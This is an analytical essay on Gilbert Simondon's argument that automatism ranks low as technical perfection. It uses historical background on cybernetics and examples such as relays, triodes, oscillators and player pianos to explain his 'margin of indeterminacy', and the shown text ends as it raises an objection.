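# Open machines and automatism: Gilbert Simondon's measure of technical perfection

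## Simondon, cybernetics and the machines of the 1950s

Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989) was a French philosopher who wrote on technology, psychology and how individual things come to exist. He is best known for *Du mode d'existence des objets techniques*, a 1958 book on how machines work, how they develop and what place they should have in culture.

In the introduction to that book, Simondon claims, against a common idea of technical progress, that automatism is a fairly low degree of technical perfection. By automatism he means a machine's capacity to run through a predetermined operation without outside intervention. A more advanced machine is open, meaning that its construction leaves part of its operation undetermined (he calls this a margin of indeterminacy) so that outside information can settle it. A set of open machines needs a human to organise it, much as an orchestra needs a conductor.

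### Life and works

Simondon, a native of Saint-Étienne, studied at the École normale supérieure in Paris and qualified as a philosophy teacher in 1948. He taught at the Lycée Descartes in Tours until 1955. *Formation sur Gilbert Simondon (1re journée)* (Crevoisier and Widmaier, 2023), a set of notes for a training course, lists Greek, Latin, literature and physics among his subjects, as well as philosophy. From 1953 he also took a practical interest in technology lessons for younger pupils, according to Éduscol, the French education ministry's website for teachers. He went on to teach psychology at Poitiers and, from 1963, at the Sorbonne. In Paris he founded a laboratory of general psychology and technology (Heredia, 2019, *About the Reading and Conceptualization of Cybernetics in Simondon's Philosophy*). Persistent psychological suffering ended his career in 1983.

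Simondon defended two theses in 1958, as French doctoral candidates then did. Jean Hyppolite, a leading interpreter of Hegel, directed the main one, *L'individuation à la lumière des notions de forme et d'information*. It is about individuation, the process by which an individual comes to exist. Simondon began with this process and took the growth of a crystal as one of his models, whereas philosophers had usually begun with the finished individual, such as a stone or a person, and asked what makes it the thing it is. Georges Canguilhem, a philosopher and historian of the life sciences, directed the complementary thesis, which became the book on technical objects. *Introduction to Simondon*, published by the journal *Radical Philosophy*, treats the two theses and a 1965 essay, "Culture and Technics", as a single project with the political motive of bringing technology back into culture by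 teaching it.

Aubier published the complementary thesis, the book on machines, at once. The main thesis came out in two parts, in 1964 and 1989, and did not appear as a single volume until 2005. The first complete English translation of the book on machines, *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, by Cecile Malaspina and John Rogove, appeared in 2017, almost sixty years after the original.

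Interest in Simondon had grown a good deal by then. Heßler's *Gilbert Simondon und die Existenzweise technischer Objekte* (2016) describes an at times euphoric reception in media and cultural studies, although historians of technology had hardly read him. Book-length studies continue to appear, including Alioui's *Le symbolisme technologique de Gilbert Simondon* (2025).

### Elements, individuals and ensembles

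Simondon distinguishes three levels of technical reality. An element is a component, such as a spark plug. An individual is a machine that works as a unit, such as a car engine. An ensemble is a set of machines working together, such as a factory. The distinction matters for his claim about automatism because he places the human being among the machines of an ensemble, which someone has to make compatible with one another.

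Simondon judges a technical object by how it works, not by its use. Classifying objects by use, he points out in *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, groups together things that have little in common. People call steam engines and spring-driven motors "engines", yet a spring motor has more in common with a crossbow than with a steam engine. Similarly, an electric clock has more in common with a doorbell than with a pendulum clock. He prefers to follow a line of descent. On this view, the petrol engine is the whole succession of engines from the first ones to those now on the road, rather than any particular engine. The object's technicity, its properly technical quality, passes down this line.

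Along such a line, technical objects tend toward what Simondon calls concretization, in which parts that each did one job come to do several and the object comes to form one coherent system. His best-known example is the air-cooled engine. Early builders added fins to the outside of the cylinder head only to carry away heat. In later engines the fins also act as ribs that stop the head from deforming under the pressure of the gases. Because a ribbed head is stiffer, the builder can make it thinner, and a thinner head loses heat faster, so the ribbing also improves the cooling. Simondon calls the later engine concrete and the early one abstract, because the early engine's designer conceived each part separately and gave it a single function. In his view, no machine becomes wholly concrete, since no engineer can predict every physical effect inside it. The inner coherence that concretization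 brings is also in tension with his praise of openness.

An added device does not always make a machine more concrete. Simondon's example is an X-ray tube, in which a beam of electrons strikes a metal target, the anode, and heats it intensely. If the anode rotates, the heat spreads around a ring and the tube can carry more power. But if the rotation stops, the beam melts the anode almost instantly. Manufacturers therefore add a relay that supplies the high voltage only while current flows to the anode's motor. The relay can still fail to protect the anode, because current may flow to the motor when the anode has jammed. Most of the beam's energy still turns into heat, so Simondon counts the rotating anode as a minor improvement, one that reduces the harm from a defect without removing it. He warns that an accumulation of such remedies can give a false impression of steady progress.

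### Feedback and cybernetics

Much of the book responds to cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book. The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, in which the result of a process affects the process itself.

The governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines is a simple case. The engine's shaft spins a pair of weights on hinged arms. When the engine runs too fast, the weights swing outward and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, so less steam enters and the engine slows. When it runs too slowly, the weights sink, the valve opens and the engine picks up speed. Cause and effect form a circle, because the engine's speed controls the flow of steam, which in turn controls the speed. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction opposes the deviation. In positive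 feedback the response adds to the deviation, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

Wiener proposed that the same circular pattern occurs in machines and in living bodies, for instance when a person reaching for a glass keeps correcting the hand's movement. Simondon regarded this circular causality as the essential part of cybernetics. Heredia explains that he distinguished cybernetics from information theory, the mathematics of signal transmission associated with Claude Shannon. Information theory deals with signals that pass between separate things, while cybernetics deals with a single thing that regulates itself by the results of its activity. Simondon compared the importance of Wiener's work for the twentieth century with that of Descartes's *Discourse on Method* for the seventeenth. He also wanted schools to teach cybernetics,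 and wrote that a child should know what self-regulation is just as it knows the theorems of mathematics.

In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, Simondon credits cybernetics with "the first inductive study of technical objects", meaning that cyberneticians learned from working machines instead of treating them as mere applications of a theory. But he objects that they started from automata as a special class of machines. He argues that no such class exists, because all technical objects are automatic to some degree. He also rejects the assumption that a self-regulating device and a living being are the same kind of thing.

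### How cybernetics came to France

In the English-speaking countries, cybernetics benefited from war work because the armed forces needed better control systems for their weapons. France had no comparable programme. Its science faculties had also long preferred pure mathematics to technical training, as Sunseri (2023) recounts in *"Ciberneretica" simondoniana*. The French learned about cybernetics through books, newspapers and visits. Wiener's *Cybernetics* was published simultaneously in Paris and the United States in 1948, and on 28 December that year Dominique Dubarle introduced the field to readers of *Le Monde*. In 1949 the mathematician Robert Vallée proposed a circle for cybernetic studies, which formed two years later with the physicist Louis de Broglie as honorary president. Wiener lectured at the Collège de France in 1950 and 1951. In January 1951 he and Louis Couffignal, who had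 planned a digital computer before the war, held an international conference in Paris on calculating machines and human thought.

French readers took different things from cybernetics. De Broglie and Couffignal concentrated on signals and information and showed little interest in feedback. Engineers such as Albert Ducrocq worked on automata. Jean-Marie Faverge studied how to fit machines to their operators, a field known in English as human engineering. Heredia bases this account on Simondon's own surveys, so it reflects the preferences of Simondon, who was hardest on the enthusiasts for automata and warmest towards Faverge. Many French commentators took cybernetics for an attempt to reduce thought to a mechanism. Simondon answered in a 1956 course that the real subject was the coupling of a human being and a machine in one functional unit, not the replacement of one by the other.

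Simondon first tried to organise research on cybernetics in 1953, when he invited Louis Althusser and Michel Foucault, both at the start of their careers, to join a study group, but nothing came of it. In 1962 he helped to organise a colloquium on the concept of information at Royaumont Abbey, north of Paris. Iliadis, Biswas Mellamphy and colleagues (2015), in *Book Symposium on Le concept d'information dans la science contemporaine*, list Wiener, Couffignal, the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot and the biologist André Lwoff among the speakers. Bardin and Carrozzini (2016), in *Organising invention through technical mentality*, credit Simondon with the programme, which moved from technical matters through logic and human problems to philosophy.

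At Royaumont, Simondon introduced Wiener and gave a paper, though the published proceedings contain only an abstract of it. He said he had wanted the meeting because researchers were applying the notion of information far from its origins in the exact sciences and submarine cable engineering, sometimes only as a metaphor and sometimes wrongly. He took this as a sign that the human sciences needed a wider concept of information than the engineers had supplied.

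### Automatic machines and the debate about work

By the time Simondon defended his theses, the word "automatic" had a definite meaning in industry because of machines such as transfer lines and servomechanisms. On a transfer line, conveyors carry a part such as an engine block from one machine tool to the next, and the tools cut or drill it without a worker guiding them. A servomechanism uses feedback to control movement. It measures the position of a rudder or cutting tool, compares it with the position the operator has ordered, and drives a motor until the two match.

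Early computers were rare and bulky, and many used electron tubes, in which a small voltage on a wire grid controls a larger current. Simondon knew these tubes well and used them as a second example of concretization. Engineers added a grid to the three-electrode tube, the triode, just to screen two of its parts from each other. The new grid also accelerated the electrons, and the tube's amplification rose to around 200, several times the triode's.

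Carmakers had discovered that automatism sells. In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, Simondon objects that some of them fitted servomechanisms to controls that drivers could easily work by their own strength. Some also advertised the removal of the starting crank as proof that a car was modern. Without the crank, the driver can start the engine only if the battery holds a charge. He says this makes the car technically more complicated, although the manufacturers presented it as a simplification.

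Automation, the use of automatism to organise industrial work, provoked an agitated debate in the 1950s. Heßler finds two opposed positions in it. Some writers feared that machines would enslave or replace workers, or leave them only cleaning, greasing and clearing away waste. The fear was deep because many people then believed that work makes people human. Other writers saw the human being as a sovereign who commands the automatic factory by pressing buttons.

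In France, Jacques Ellul published a gloomy account of technology, *La technique ou l'enjeu du siècle*, in 1954. Two years later the sociologist Georges Friedmann published *Le travail en miettes* ("work in crumbs"), on the division of industrial labour into small repeated tasks. Simondon cites few of his contemporaries, so Heßler has to infer much of his part in the debate from shared themes, but Simondon's three-page bibliography does include Friedmann's book. Bardin and Carrozzini trace much of Simondon's thinking about alienated labour to Friedmann. Simondon extended the idea of alienation from the worker to the inventor, who in industry no longer makes the thing invented.

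Simondon was satisfied with neither the frightened nor the triumphant picture of automation. He disputed the standard, held by automation's admirers, that the more automatic a machine is, the more perfect it must be. He did not want to go back to craftwork either, since modern societies depend on temperatures and pressures that no one can produce with the body and a hand tool.

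## Why Simondon ranks automatism low

Simondon makes his case against automatism in one paragraph of the 1958 introduction, which Crevoisier and Widmaier reproduce in their course notes. He begins with the admirers who equate automatism with perfection, whom he calls idolaters of the machine. They expect that enough automatism would eventually join all machines together in a "machine of all machines". Simondon answers them with a few brief assertions and no examples. Most of the support comes later, in the book's first chapter, *Genesis of the Technical Object*. Set out in order, the argument has four premises:

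1. Making a machine automatic means giving up many ways in which it could have operated and many uses it could have had.
2. Automatism, like the industrial automation that makes use of it, has an economic or social meaning more than a technical one.
3. A completely closed machine, which runs through a predetermined operation, can give only crude results.
4. The technical perfection of a machine depends on how it works, not on the profit or prestige it brings.

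Simondon concludes that automatism is a low degree of perfection, and therefore a poor measure of it, because it reduces a machine's uses and gives crude results. His remark about economics explains why people still prize automatism, but it counts against them only if profit is no part of technical perfection. The argument therefore needs premise 4, which Simondon defends in the first chapter but does not state in the paragraph itself. He cannot mean that automatism is simply a defect, since he thinks every technical object is automatic to some degree.

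Simondon thinks the hope for a machine of all machines fails because automatism is the wrong way to join machines. Suppose a cutting machine feeds a press, and each runs at its own fixed rate. When the blade wears and the cutter slows down, the press comes down on nothing. Making either machine more rigidly automatic would not help, because the press has to respond to whether a part has arrived. In Simondon's view, this sensitivity to outside information allows machines to form an ensemble.

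Later in the book, Simondon returns to the phrase "machine of all machines", denying that there is one but allowing that a thought can encompass all machines. A blog essay, *The Secret Life of Machines* (2023), quotes this passage. The blogger suspects that Simondon may want something similar, since he asks people to join machines together, perhaps into an "informational mega-machine". But Simondon leaves the joining to a person who understands the machines, so the result is not a single automaton.

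### The crank and the servomechanism

Simondon's fullest example of automatism presented as progress is the car, with its needless servomechanisms and its missing starting crank. The crank was a second way to start the engine, so removing it takes away a possible operation, as expected from premise 1, without improving how the engine runs. Simondon calls the result more "analytic", meaning that the engine now depends on a separate system that can fail while the engine itself is sound. He ranks ignition methods in the same way, from most to least abstract: a battery and coil, a magneto (a small generator that the engine turns), and the diesel principle, in which the heat of compressed air ignites the fuel.

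The manufacturers' motive illustrates premise 2. They played on the unpleasant image of an engine that is hard to start, so that cars that still had a crank seemed old-fashioned and slightly ridiculous. Simondon concludes that the car carries too much social meaning to be well suited to technical progress, and that its improvements come from aircraft, ships and lorries. He thinks aircraft designers have to make their engines as concrete as they can, because aircraft need to be safe and light.

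Simondon objects to the loss of the crank as a reserve, not to the starter motor itself. Electric starting had advantages, since a crank could kick back and break the driver's arm, and some people lacked the strength to swing it. A car with both keeps those advantages and can still be started by hand.

The servomechanism is a weaker example. Power steering adds force to a movement the driver is making and does not run through a predetermined operation, so it hardly counts as automatic on Simondon's own account. His complaint also applies only where the driver's strength is enough. On a heavy lorry or a ship, a servomechanism lets one person do what would otherwise be impossible. The car therefore shows only that manufacturers add some automatism for display, not that automatism as such ranks low.

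### Hypertely

Premise 1 rests on a more general idea that Simondon calls hypertely. An object is hypertelic when its makers have adapted it so closely to one set of conditions that a small change in them makes it useless. His 1958 book gives the example of an electric clock that keeps time by the frequency of the mains. A clock that is accurate in America, where the current alternates sixty times a second, would lose ten minutes an hour in France, where it alternates fifty times.

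Simondon also finds over-adaptation in living things that people have specialised. *Culture and technics* (Simondon, 1965) describes gardeners who prune giant trees into dwarfs, or breed varieties that flower all year without yielding anything. The first chapter of the 1958 book similarly describes a greenhouse plant whose double flowers have only petals and never bear fruit, so gardeners have to propagate it by grafting. The plant has lost its resistance to cold, drought and strong sun, and the greenhouse's heating and watering systems now do the regulating it once did for itself.

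Automatism encourages this kind of dependence. To make a machine run unattended, an engineer usually has to fix its operating conditions in advance, for instance by supplying it with identical parts and a steady voltage, and someone then has to maintain those conditions. A transfer line built for one engine block may need extensive rebuilding when the firm designs another. Simondon defines artificiality as an object's need for people to protect it from the natural world. By that definition, an over-specialised automatic machine is highly artificial, even though it appears to run without help.

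In an essay on the limits of human progress, Simondon extends this idea to whole lines of development, writing that excessive automatism coincides with the end of an evolution. He thinks language reached that state at the close of the ancient world, when it became a matter for grammarians and formal logicians. Extreme automatism would then be a sign that a line of machines has little left to develop.

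Hypertely, or over-adaptation, makes premise 1 more serious, because a hypertelic machine loses some of its possible uses and also the ability to keep working when circumstances change. But a machine need not be automatic to be hypertelic. A spanner that fits only one bolt is hypertelic too, and an engineer can design an automatic machine for varied conditions. Automatism carries a risk of over-adaptation, and the size of that risk depends on the design.

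### Automatism and the range of uses

The programmable computer is the obvious counterexample to premise 1. In the nineteenth century, the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed an analytical engine that would carry out any sequence of calculations its operator supplied on punched cards. *Aliénation, travail et culture technique chez Simondon* (Reigeluth, 2017) describes it as one of the first machines conceived for general use, because its behaviour could vary with its program and was not permanently fixed by its structure. The same modern computer can play chess, keep accounts or steer a telescope, and it can run each program from beginning to end without help. Automatism has multiplied the computer's uses, although Simondon expected it to reduce them.

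Simondon paid little attention to this case. Alioui finds computers conspicuously absent from his work, and thinks his philosophy has room for Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer only as a curiosity of no great technological interest. But Simondon did know about calculating machines. Alombert, in *La question de la technique chez Gilbert Simondon*, reprints a 1953 text in which he discusses one at the Institut Blaise Pascal. The same selection includes part of a note on individuation, written to follow the conclusion of his main thesis. In it he begins to reply, writing that all machines are like calculating machines. Their basic rules stay fixed throughout an operation, and carrying it out does not change them. Alioui (2025), in *Penser le « numérique » avec Gilbert Simondon*, makes the related point that nobody can modify the text of a program while the machine is executing it.

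According to this reply, the computer has many uses because its builders left its operation for a programmer to determine later. Automatism begins when the program starts, and the machine must then follow that program until the run ends. The reply correctly explains the computer's versatility, but it overstates how closed a run is. Computers switch between programs many times a second and take in new data as they work. Some programs even rewrite their own instructions, so the processor's rules may be the only ones that stay fixed.

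If, as the reply suggests, a machine can be highly automatic during each run and highly adaptable between runs, then automatism and adaptability vary independently. Automatism would still be a poor measure of perfection, but no longer because it sacrifices uses.

Simondon's account of the diesel engine raises a different problem for premise 1. In a petrol engine of his time, fuel and air could mix at any moment before they entered the cylinder. In a diesel, the fuel has to enter just as the piston reaches the top of its stroke, when the compressed air is hottest. Simondon says this leaves the manufacturer less freedom and the user less tolerance, yet he considers the diesel the more concrete engine. So giving up possible ways of operating cannot by itself make a machine less perfect.

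His defenders can answer that the diesel gets something in return. The heat of compression, which could make the mixture detonate in the petrol engine, lights the fuel in the diesel, so a harmful side effect has become part of how the engine works. Taking the crank off a car brings no such gain. Premise 1 is therefore defensible if it refers to sacrifices with no compensating gain in how the machine itself works, but then someone has to examine each automatic machine to find out whether it involves such a sacrifice.

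### Working well and serving a purpose

Premises 2 and 4 depend on a distinction between how well a machine works and how useful, profitable or impressive it is. Simondon's best evidence for the distinction is the car engine. He observes that a 1910 engine is better than a 1956 engine for some uses. It can overheat badly without seizing up, partly because it contains no fragile alloys, and its magneto lets it run without a battery. Engines from scrapped cars of that age ran reliably in fishing boats. Simondon still regards the 1956 engine as more advanced, because its parts depend on one another much more closely. For example, the shape of the combustion chamber goes with a certain compression ratio, which requires a certain spark timing.

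In *Simondon et la question des âges de la technique*, Barthélémy (2008) separates progress in functioning from progress in use. The two are not always easy to tell apart, even in Simondon's own examples. When Simondon discusses the fishing boat, he treats not needing a battery as only an advantage in use, but when he discusses the crank, he treats needing one as a technical fault.

Barthélémy considers the objection that Simondon separates technical progress from society and the economy, whose influence social constructivists such as Bruno Latour have set out to demonstrate. He answers, drawing partly on Xavier Guchet's work on technical evolution, that Simondon claims only limited independence for technology. Matter imposes constraints, and people cannot invent just anything at any time. Economic history can explain why people chose one technique over another, but it does not describe how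 either works.

This is a good answer to a historian, but it leaves open the more basic question of what "working well" could mean without reference to a purpose. Simondon gives part of a standard when he writes that a technical object must not destroy itself and must run stably for as long as possible. But he also praises X-ray tubes for a fine and powerful beam, qualities that are merits because doctors want clear pictures.

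A defender of premise 4 can reply that purpose enters only once, when people decide what operation the machine is to perform. After that, an engineer can compare two X-ray tubes without considering profit or prestige, so most of the premise still holds.

However, the same reply weakens premise 2, because running unattended is sometimes part of a machine's operation. A pacemaker has to keep a heart beating while the patient sleeps, and a space probe may have to act before a signal from Earth can reach it. No one automates either to save wages or impress a customer. In such machines, automatism has a technical meaning in Simondon's own sense. Premise 2 is more plausible for car accessories and for factory work that a person could do but a firm automates to reduce costs.

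### Automatic devices that do better than people

In premise 3, "crude" translates Simondon's word *sommaires*, which can also mean rudimentary. That sense suits his argument better, because the premise looks false if "crude" means inaccurate. A good mechanical watch is almost completely closed and runs through a predetermined operation, yet it keeps time better than anyone could by counting. However accurate it is, the watch gives only one kind of result. If "crude" means rudimentary, the premise is close to a truism, since a machine that takes in nothing from outside can do only what its builders provided for.

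Simondon admits that automatic machines can outdo people. In the 1953 text he explains that the calculating machine at the Institut Blaise Pascal worked in binary numbers, which a person could use only with extreme mental effort. People do better with decimal numbers, but a large decimal machine would need many more parts. He concludes that an automaton performs a human task by whatever method suits its own structure and need not imitate a person. In the note on individuation he calls the machine a better automaton than a person because it is more precise and stable, while a human being makes "a rather dangerous automaton", always liable to invent something new.

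Simondon's low ranking of automatism is harder to defend when a machine must react faster than a person can. In his example of an X-ray tube with a rotating anode, the metal melts almost at once if the anode stops. No operator could cut the current in time, but an automatic relay might. Safety engineers defend much automation on similar grounds. Simondon thinks little of the relay, but it remains useful until someone invents a better tube.

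The best defense of Simondon is that devices of this kind succeed because they take in information. His relay is unreliable because it does not sense the rotation, and a device that did would protect the tube better. Pacemakers developed in the same direction. Early implanted models sent pulses at a fixed rate, whatever the heart was doing. Later ones detect the heart's own beats and send a pulse only when a beat fails to come. Both kinds run without intervention, so the later pacemaker is no less automatic than the early one, but it is better because it responds to the patient.

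The reply is convincing, but it shows how narrow premise 3 is. Few of automation's admirers wanted machines closed to everything outside them, and industry in the 1950s already used servomechanisms, which continually measure their own results. The admirers could accept the premise, fit their automatic machines with sensors and keep their ideal. They would then disagree with Simondon about whether such machines still need a person among them.

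### A passage that seems to reverse the ranking

In the note on individuation, Simondon appears to contradict the introduction. He writes that a machine is more perfect the more its automatism allows it to regulate itself according to its predetermined end. The two texts also seem to disagree about the margin of indeterminacy. In the introduction, such a margin raises a machine's technicity. In the note, a machine that adjusts its own regulating mechanisms reduces its margin as it takes in data from its surroundings.

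A change of mind is an unlikely explanation. According to Alioui, Simondon withdrew the note before he defended his thesis and restored it for the 1989 edition. He may have withdrawn it because he had doubts, but he could have had other reasons, and he would hardly have restored a text he had come to reject.

In context, Simondon is comparing machines with human beings, who can change their goals during their lives. A machine cannot do this, so the best it can do is reach the goal its builder gave it. "Perfect" here seems to mean perfect of its kind. A machine can be an excellent automaton even though automatism is a low degree of perfection, just as a pupil can get full marks in an easy exam.

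Other parts of the note support this reading. Simondon describes how the self-regulating machine adapts as *dressage*, the training of an animal, which makes behaviour more and more stereotyped and ties it ever more closely to one environment. This is almost a description of hypertely. He also uses the phrase "perfect automaton", not as praise, for people who fit smoothly into a closed community.

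The two texts also deal with different machines. In the introduction, Simondon criticizes a machine completely closed on itself. The machine in the note uses outside data to correct itself, so it already has some of the sensitivity he praises in the introduction. This also removes part of the conflict about the margin. Outside information can affect a machine only by settling something that was unsettled, so every use of information temporarily reduces the machine's indeterminacy.

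The remaining difficulty is that the note describes a lasting reduction in the machine's margin. A thermostat can turn the heating on and an hour later turn it off, so it keeps its margin. The machine in the note gradually uses up its margin, because its range of responses narrows as it works. Simondon does not mention there that a machine might adapt without becoming more rigid, although his praise of open machines in the introduction seems to require this possibility.

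Reading "perfect" as "perfect of its kind" reconciles the two texts most convincingly and fits Simondon's contrast between machines and people. However, this reading does not support premise 4 in its strictest form. In the note, Simondon measures a machine's perfection by how well it achieves the end its builder chose, so even he sometimes described good working by referring to the machine's purpose.

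## What the margin of indeterminacy is

Simondon measures technical perfection by the margin of indeterminacy rather than by automatism. He explains how the margin works in Part Two, "L'homme et l'objet technique" (the human being and the technical object), of the 1958 book.

According to Part Two, a machine that can receive information concentrates its indeterminacy at certain critical points or moments. At these points, the machine's construction determines the possible outcomes, and a signal from outside determines which one occurs. Everywhere else, the construction alone determines what happens.

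A machine's operation, *y*, depends on its construction and energy supply, *c*, and on a signal from outside, *s*, so *y* = *f*(*c*, *s*). The machine has a margin of indeterminacy if different signals lead to different operations while *c* stays the same. Simondon's examples add two conditions. The signal acts at a place or moment that the construction provides for it, and it directs energy that comes from another source.

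The margin of indeterminacy has limits. In the note on individuation that Alombert reprints, Simondon observes that an automaton's structure determines in advance what kind of information it can acquire. A thermostat, for example, responds to temperature but not to smoke.

### How a weak signal controls a strong current

A relay is a switch worked by an electromagnet. A weak current, for instance from a distant telegraph key, passes through a coil and magnetises its iron core. The core pulls a small hinged plate towards it against a spring, and the plate closes a pair of contacts in a separate circuit. That circuit has its own battery, which can ring a bell, run a motor or feed the next stretch of telegraph line. When the weak current stops, the spring pulls the plate back and the strong current stops too. A few hundredths of an ampere in the coil can control several amperes in the other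 circuit.

The strong current gets all of its energy from the second battery and none from the weak current. The battery could have supplied that energy before the signal came. The battery and wiring make the strong current possible, but they do not determine whether it flows.

A triode works on the same principle, except that it varies the current continuously where a relay only switches it on or off. Inside a vacuum tube, a heated cathode gives off electrons, and a positively charged anode attracts them. The more negative the wire grid between them is, the more electrons it turns back, until none get through. Because the grid is much closer to the cathode than the anode is, a one-volt change at the grid may affect the current as much as a twenty-volt change at the anode. If such a tube has an internal resistance of 10,000 ohms and feeds a load of 10,000 ohms, the tube and load share the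 twenty volts equally, so a one-volt change at the grid changes the voltage across the load by ten volts. The signal uses almost no power because a negative grid attracts hardly any electrons.

Simondon calls the triode a continuous relay, and his general name for such a device is a transducer. Engineers usually use this word for a device that converts one form of energy into another, such as a microphone. He first describes a transducer as a variable resistance between a store of potential energy and the place where that energy does its work. He then corrects himself, because a real resistance would use up some of the energy. An ideal transducer would only govern the passage of energy from the store to the place of work, without storing or consuming any itself. Simondon identifies this governing role with the margin of indeterminacy. Real triodes fall short of the ideal because they lose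 some energy as heat at the anode.

Simondon later changed his vocabulary. *A amplificação nos processos de informação*, the Portuguese translation of his 1962 paper for the Royaumont colloquium, distinguishes three kinds of amplification: transductive, modulating and organising. Modulating amplification works "by limitation", as a grid limits a current that would otherwise flow freely. So the device he called a transducer in 1958 became a modulator in 1962, and he now used "transductive" for amplification that spreads by recruiting more and more of its surroundings, as when a crystal grows.

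### How one oscillator synchronises another

The critical point in a relay is a place, the pair of contacts, whereas Simondon's other main example, the relaxation oscillator, has a critical moment. In a simple version, a battery slowly charges a capacitor through a resistor. When the voltage reaches the level at which a neon lamp conducts, the lamp flashes and drains the capacitor. The voltage falls until the lamp goes out, and the charging starts again.

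If the supply is *V*, the lamp lights at *V*₁ and goes out at *V*₀, and the flash itself takes negligible time, then the period is

*T* = *RC* ln[(*V* − *V*₀) / (*V* − *V*₁)],

where *R* is the resistance and *C* the capacitance. With a supply of 200 volts, a lamp that lights at 90 and goes out at 60, and an *RC* of one second, the lamp flashes about every 0.24 seconds.

Suppose a second oscillator sends brief pulses that each add five volts across the lamp. A pulse that arrives just after a flash raises the voltage from 60 to 65, which is too low to light the lamp, but once the capacitor has passed 85 volts, the same pulse lights it early. The voltage is above 85 only during about the last 0.04 seconds of each cycle, a little under a fifth of its length. If the pulses come every 0.22 seconds, one will eventually fall within this interval and set off a flash. The next pulse arrives 0.22 seconds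 later, when the lamp is again close to lighting, and from then on the lamp keeps time with the pulses. Television sets used this method to keep the beam that drew the picture in step with the broadcast.

The example shows why Simondon wants a margin of indeterminacy rather than as much indeterminacy as possible. The oscillator has to be regular enough that the pulse arrives when the lamp is nearly ready, but irregular enough to need the pulse. Simondon remarks that if two oscillators could never drift apart, like the monads of the philosopher Leibniz, which keep in step without affecting one another, a synchronising signal would carry no information for either of them. Real oscillators do drift. The essay *media time synchronicity* points out that even the quartz oscillators in digital electronics do so, and that a radio-controlled clock needs periodic correction from a reference clock elsewhere.

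Two relaxation oscillators can also send pulses to each other. They then settle on a common period that may differ slightly from the one either would have alone, and neither can be said to control the other. Simondon thinks cyberneticians paid too little attention to this mutual influence. The sudden discharge that makes an oscillator sensitive to a signal also produces a signal for other machines, so the margin lets machines form an ensemble.

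### Noise, looseness, settings and intervention

Random noise is not part of the margin of indeterminacy, because no outside signal determines it. A triode amplifier with no signal still hisses, partly because electrons leave the cathode at irregular moments, and nobody can predict the hiss from the amplifier's construction. Noise works against the margin, because it disturbs the current that the signal is supposed to control and drowns out weak signals. Simondon accordingly places information midway between pure chance and complete regularity. Similarly, he says in the note on individuation that a machine that has gone out of adjustment can behave in ways that resemble madness, but he regards this as a disturbance of its operation and not as a new capacity.

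Mechanical looseness is harder to exclude. On a worn lathe, the operator may turn the handle a few degrees before the tool moves, because the screw no longer fits its nut tightly. The tool's position within that gap depends on friction and the force of the cut, so something outside does determine it. But the force of the cut pushes the tool directly rather than controlling energy from another source. Looseness also makes the lathe less sensitive, since small movements of the handle don't move the tool.

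Simondon also uses the word "margin" in a different sense. In *Genesis of the Technical Object* he notes that a cylinder's fins may cool it best in one position and stiffen it best in another, so the builder has to compromise. He calls the distance between the two requirements a margin and defines progress as its gradual reduction. The two uses do not conflict, because a designer can close this gap without making the engine less sensitive to the throttle.

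A long list of options does not show that a machine has a margin of indeterminacy either. *Genesis of the Technical Object* describes how a manufacturer customises a car for a buyer by adding decorations and accessories to a standard engine and chassis. These additions make the car heavier and less streamlined without changing how the engine works. The buyer has chosen among many possibilities, but signals determine nothing more while the car is running than they would in the standard model.

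Simondon cannot mean just that a person can interfere with a machine, because that is true of any machine and would make them all equally open. Someone can stop a mechanical press by cutting its power cable, but its builders left nothing there for a signal to decide. The start button does provide a margin, though a very small one, because pressing it decides whether the press runs, but not how. Simondon had little regard for this sort of control. In a passage that Crevoisier and Widmaier include, he writes that a person who commands a machine remains outside it when commanding consists in setting off a prearranged process.

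### Five machines

In a music box, a spring turns a cylinder whose pins pluck the teeth of a steel comb. The pins fix the notes and their order. The listener can wind the spring or stop the cylinder, but no signal can alter the tune, so the music box has no margin of indeterminacy beyond being started and stopped.

A thermostat has a margin of indeterminacy. In older models, a strip of two metals bends as the room warms and opens an electrical contact, which turns off the heating. The margin lies at that contact. Many thermostats turn the heating on at a lower temperature than they turn it off, say at 19 and 21 degrees, to prevent rapid switching. Between those temperatures, a small change has no effect, and the thermostat resembles the neon oscillator early in its cycle.

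An automatic telephone exchange leaves still more undetermined. In the step-by-step exchanges common in the 1950s, each digit that a caller dialled produced a train of electrical pulses. An electromagnet raised a contact arm by one level for each pulse, and the arm then swept along that level until it reached a free line to the next selector. The wiring fixed which connections were possible, while the caller's pulses and the other calls in progress determined the route. The margin lay in the selectors, so two calls to the same number could take different routes depending on which lines were free.

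The player piano is a less clear case. A roll of perforated paper travels over a bar that has a hole for each note, and the piano draws air through the bar. When a perforation uncovers a hole, a little air enters and moves a valve, which connects a bellows to a vacuum strong enough to strike the key. Each note therefore has its own pneumatic relay. The piano has a margin at every hole in the bar if the roll is a signal, but if the roll is part of the piano, the instrument is a music box with a very long cylinder. Simondon's discussion of calculating machines in Part Two favours counting the roll as a signal. He argues that the counting circuits would be useless alone, and that calculation becomes possible because the machine also contains selectors and switches for a program to set. But once the roll is in place, the notes are fixed, and only the person at the pedals and levers can still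 affect loudness and tempo.

A numerically controlled lathe works from punched tape, which is comparable to the piano roll. The tape supplies a series of positions, and servomechanisms move the tool to each one. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a milling machine of this type in 1952. The servomechanisms have a margin of their own, since they respond to the tool's actual position, but neither they nor the tape make the lathe sensitive to the material. In a passage of his main thesis that Crevoisier and Widmaier also reproduce, Simondon praises the hand plane because the carpenter can feel through it whether the shaving lifts cleanly or the blade is working against the grain. He complains that power saws and lathes do violence to the wood. Numerical control does not answer this complaint, because the tool follows the programmed path through a knot just as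 it does through clear timber. Engineers can give the lathe a margin in its response to the wood by adding a sensor that slows the cut when the resistance rises.

A single machine can therefore be open at one point and closed at another, and calling a whole machine open or closed is not very informative without saying what it is open or closed to.

### The objection that nothing is undetermined

The player piano suggests a more general objection. If the piano and its roll together fully determine the notes, the same should be true of every other example. The triode and its signal together determine the current. The exchange, the dialled number and the state of the lines together determine the route. On this view, the indeterminacy comes from describing only part of a system and is not in the machine itself.

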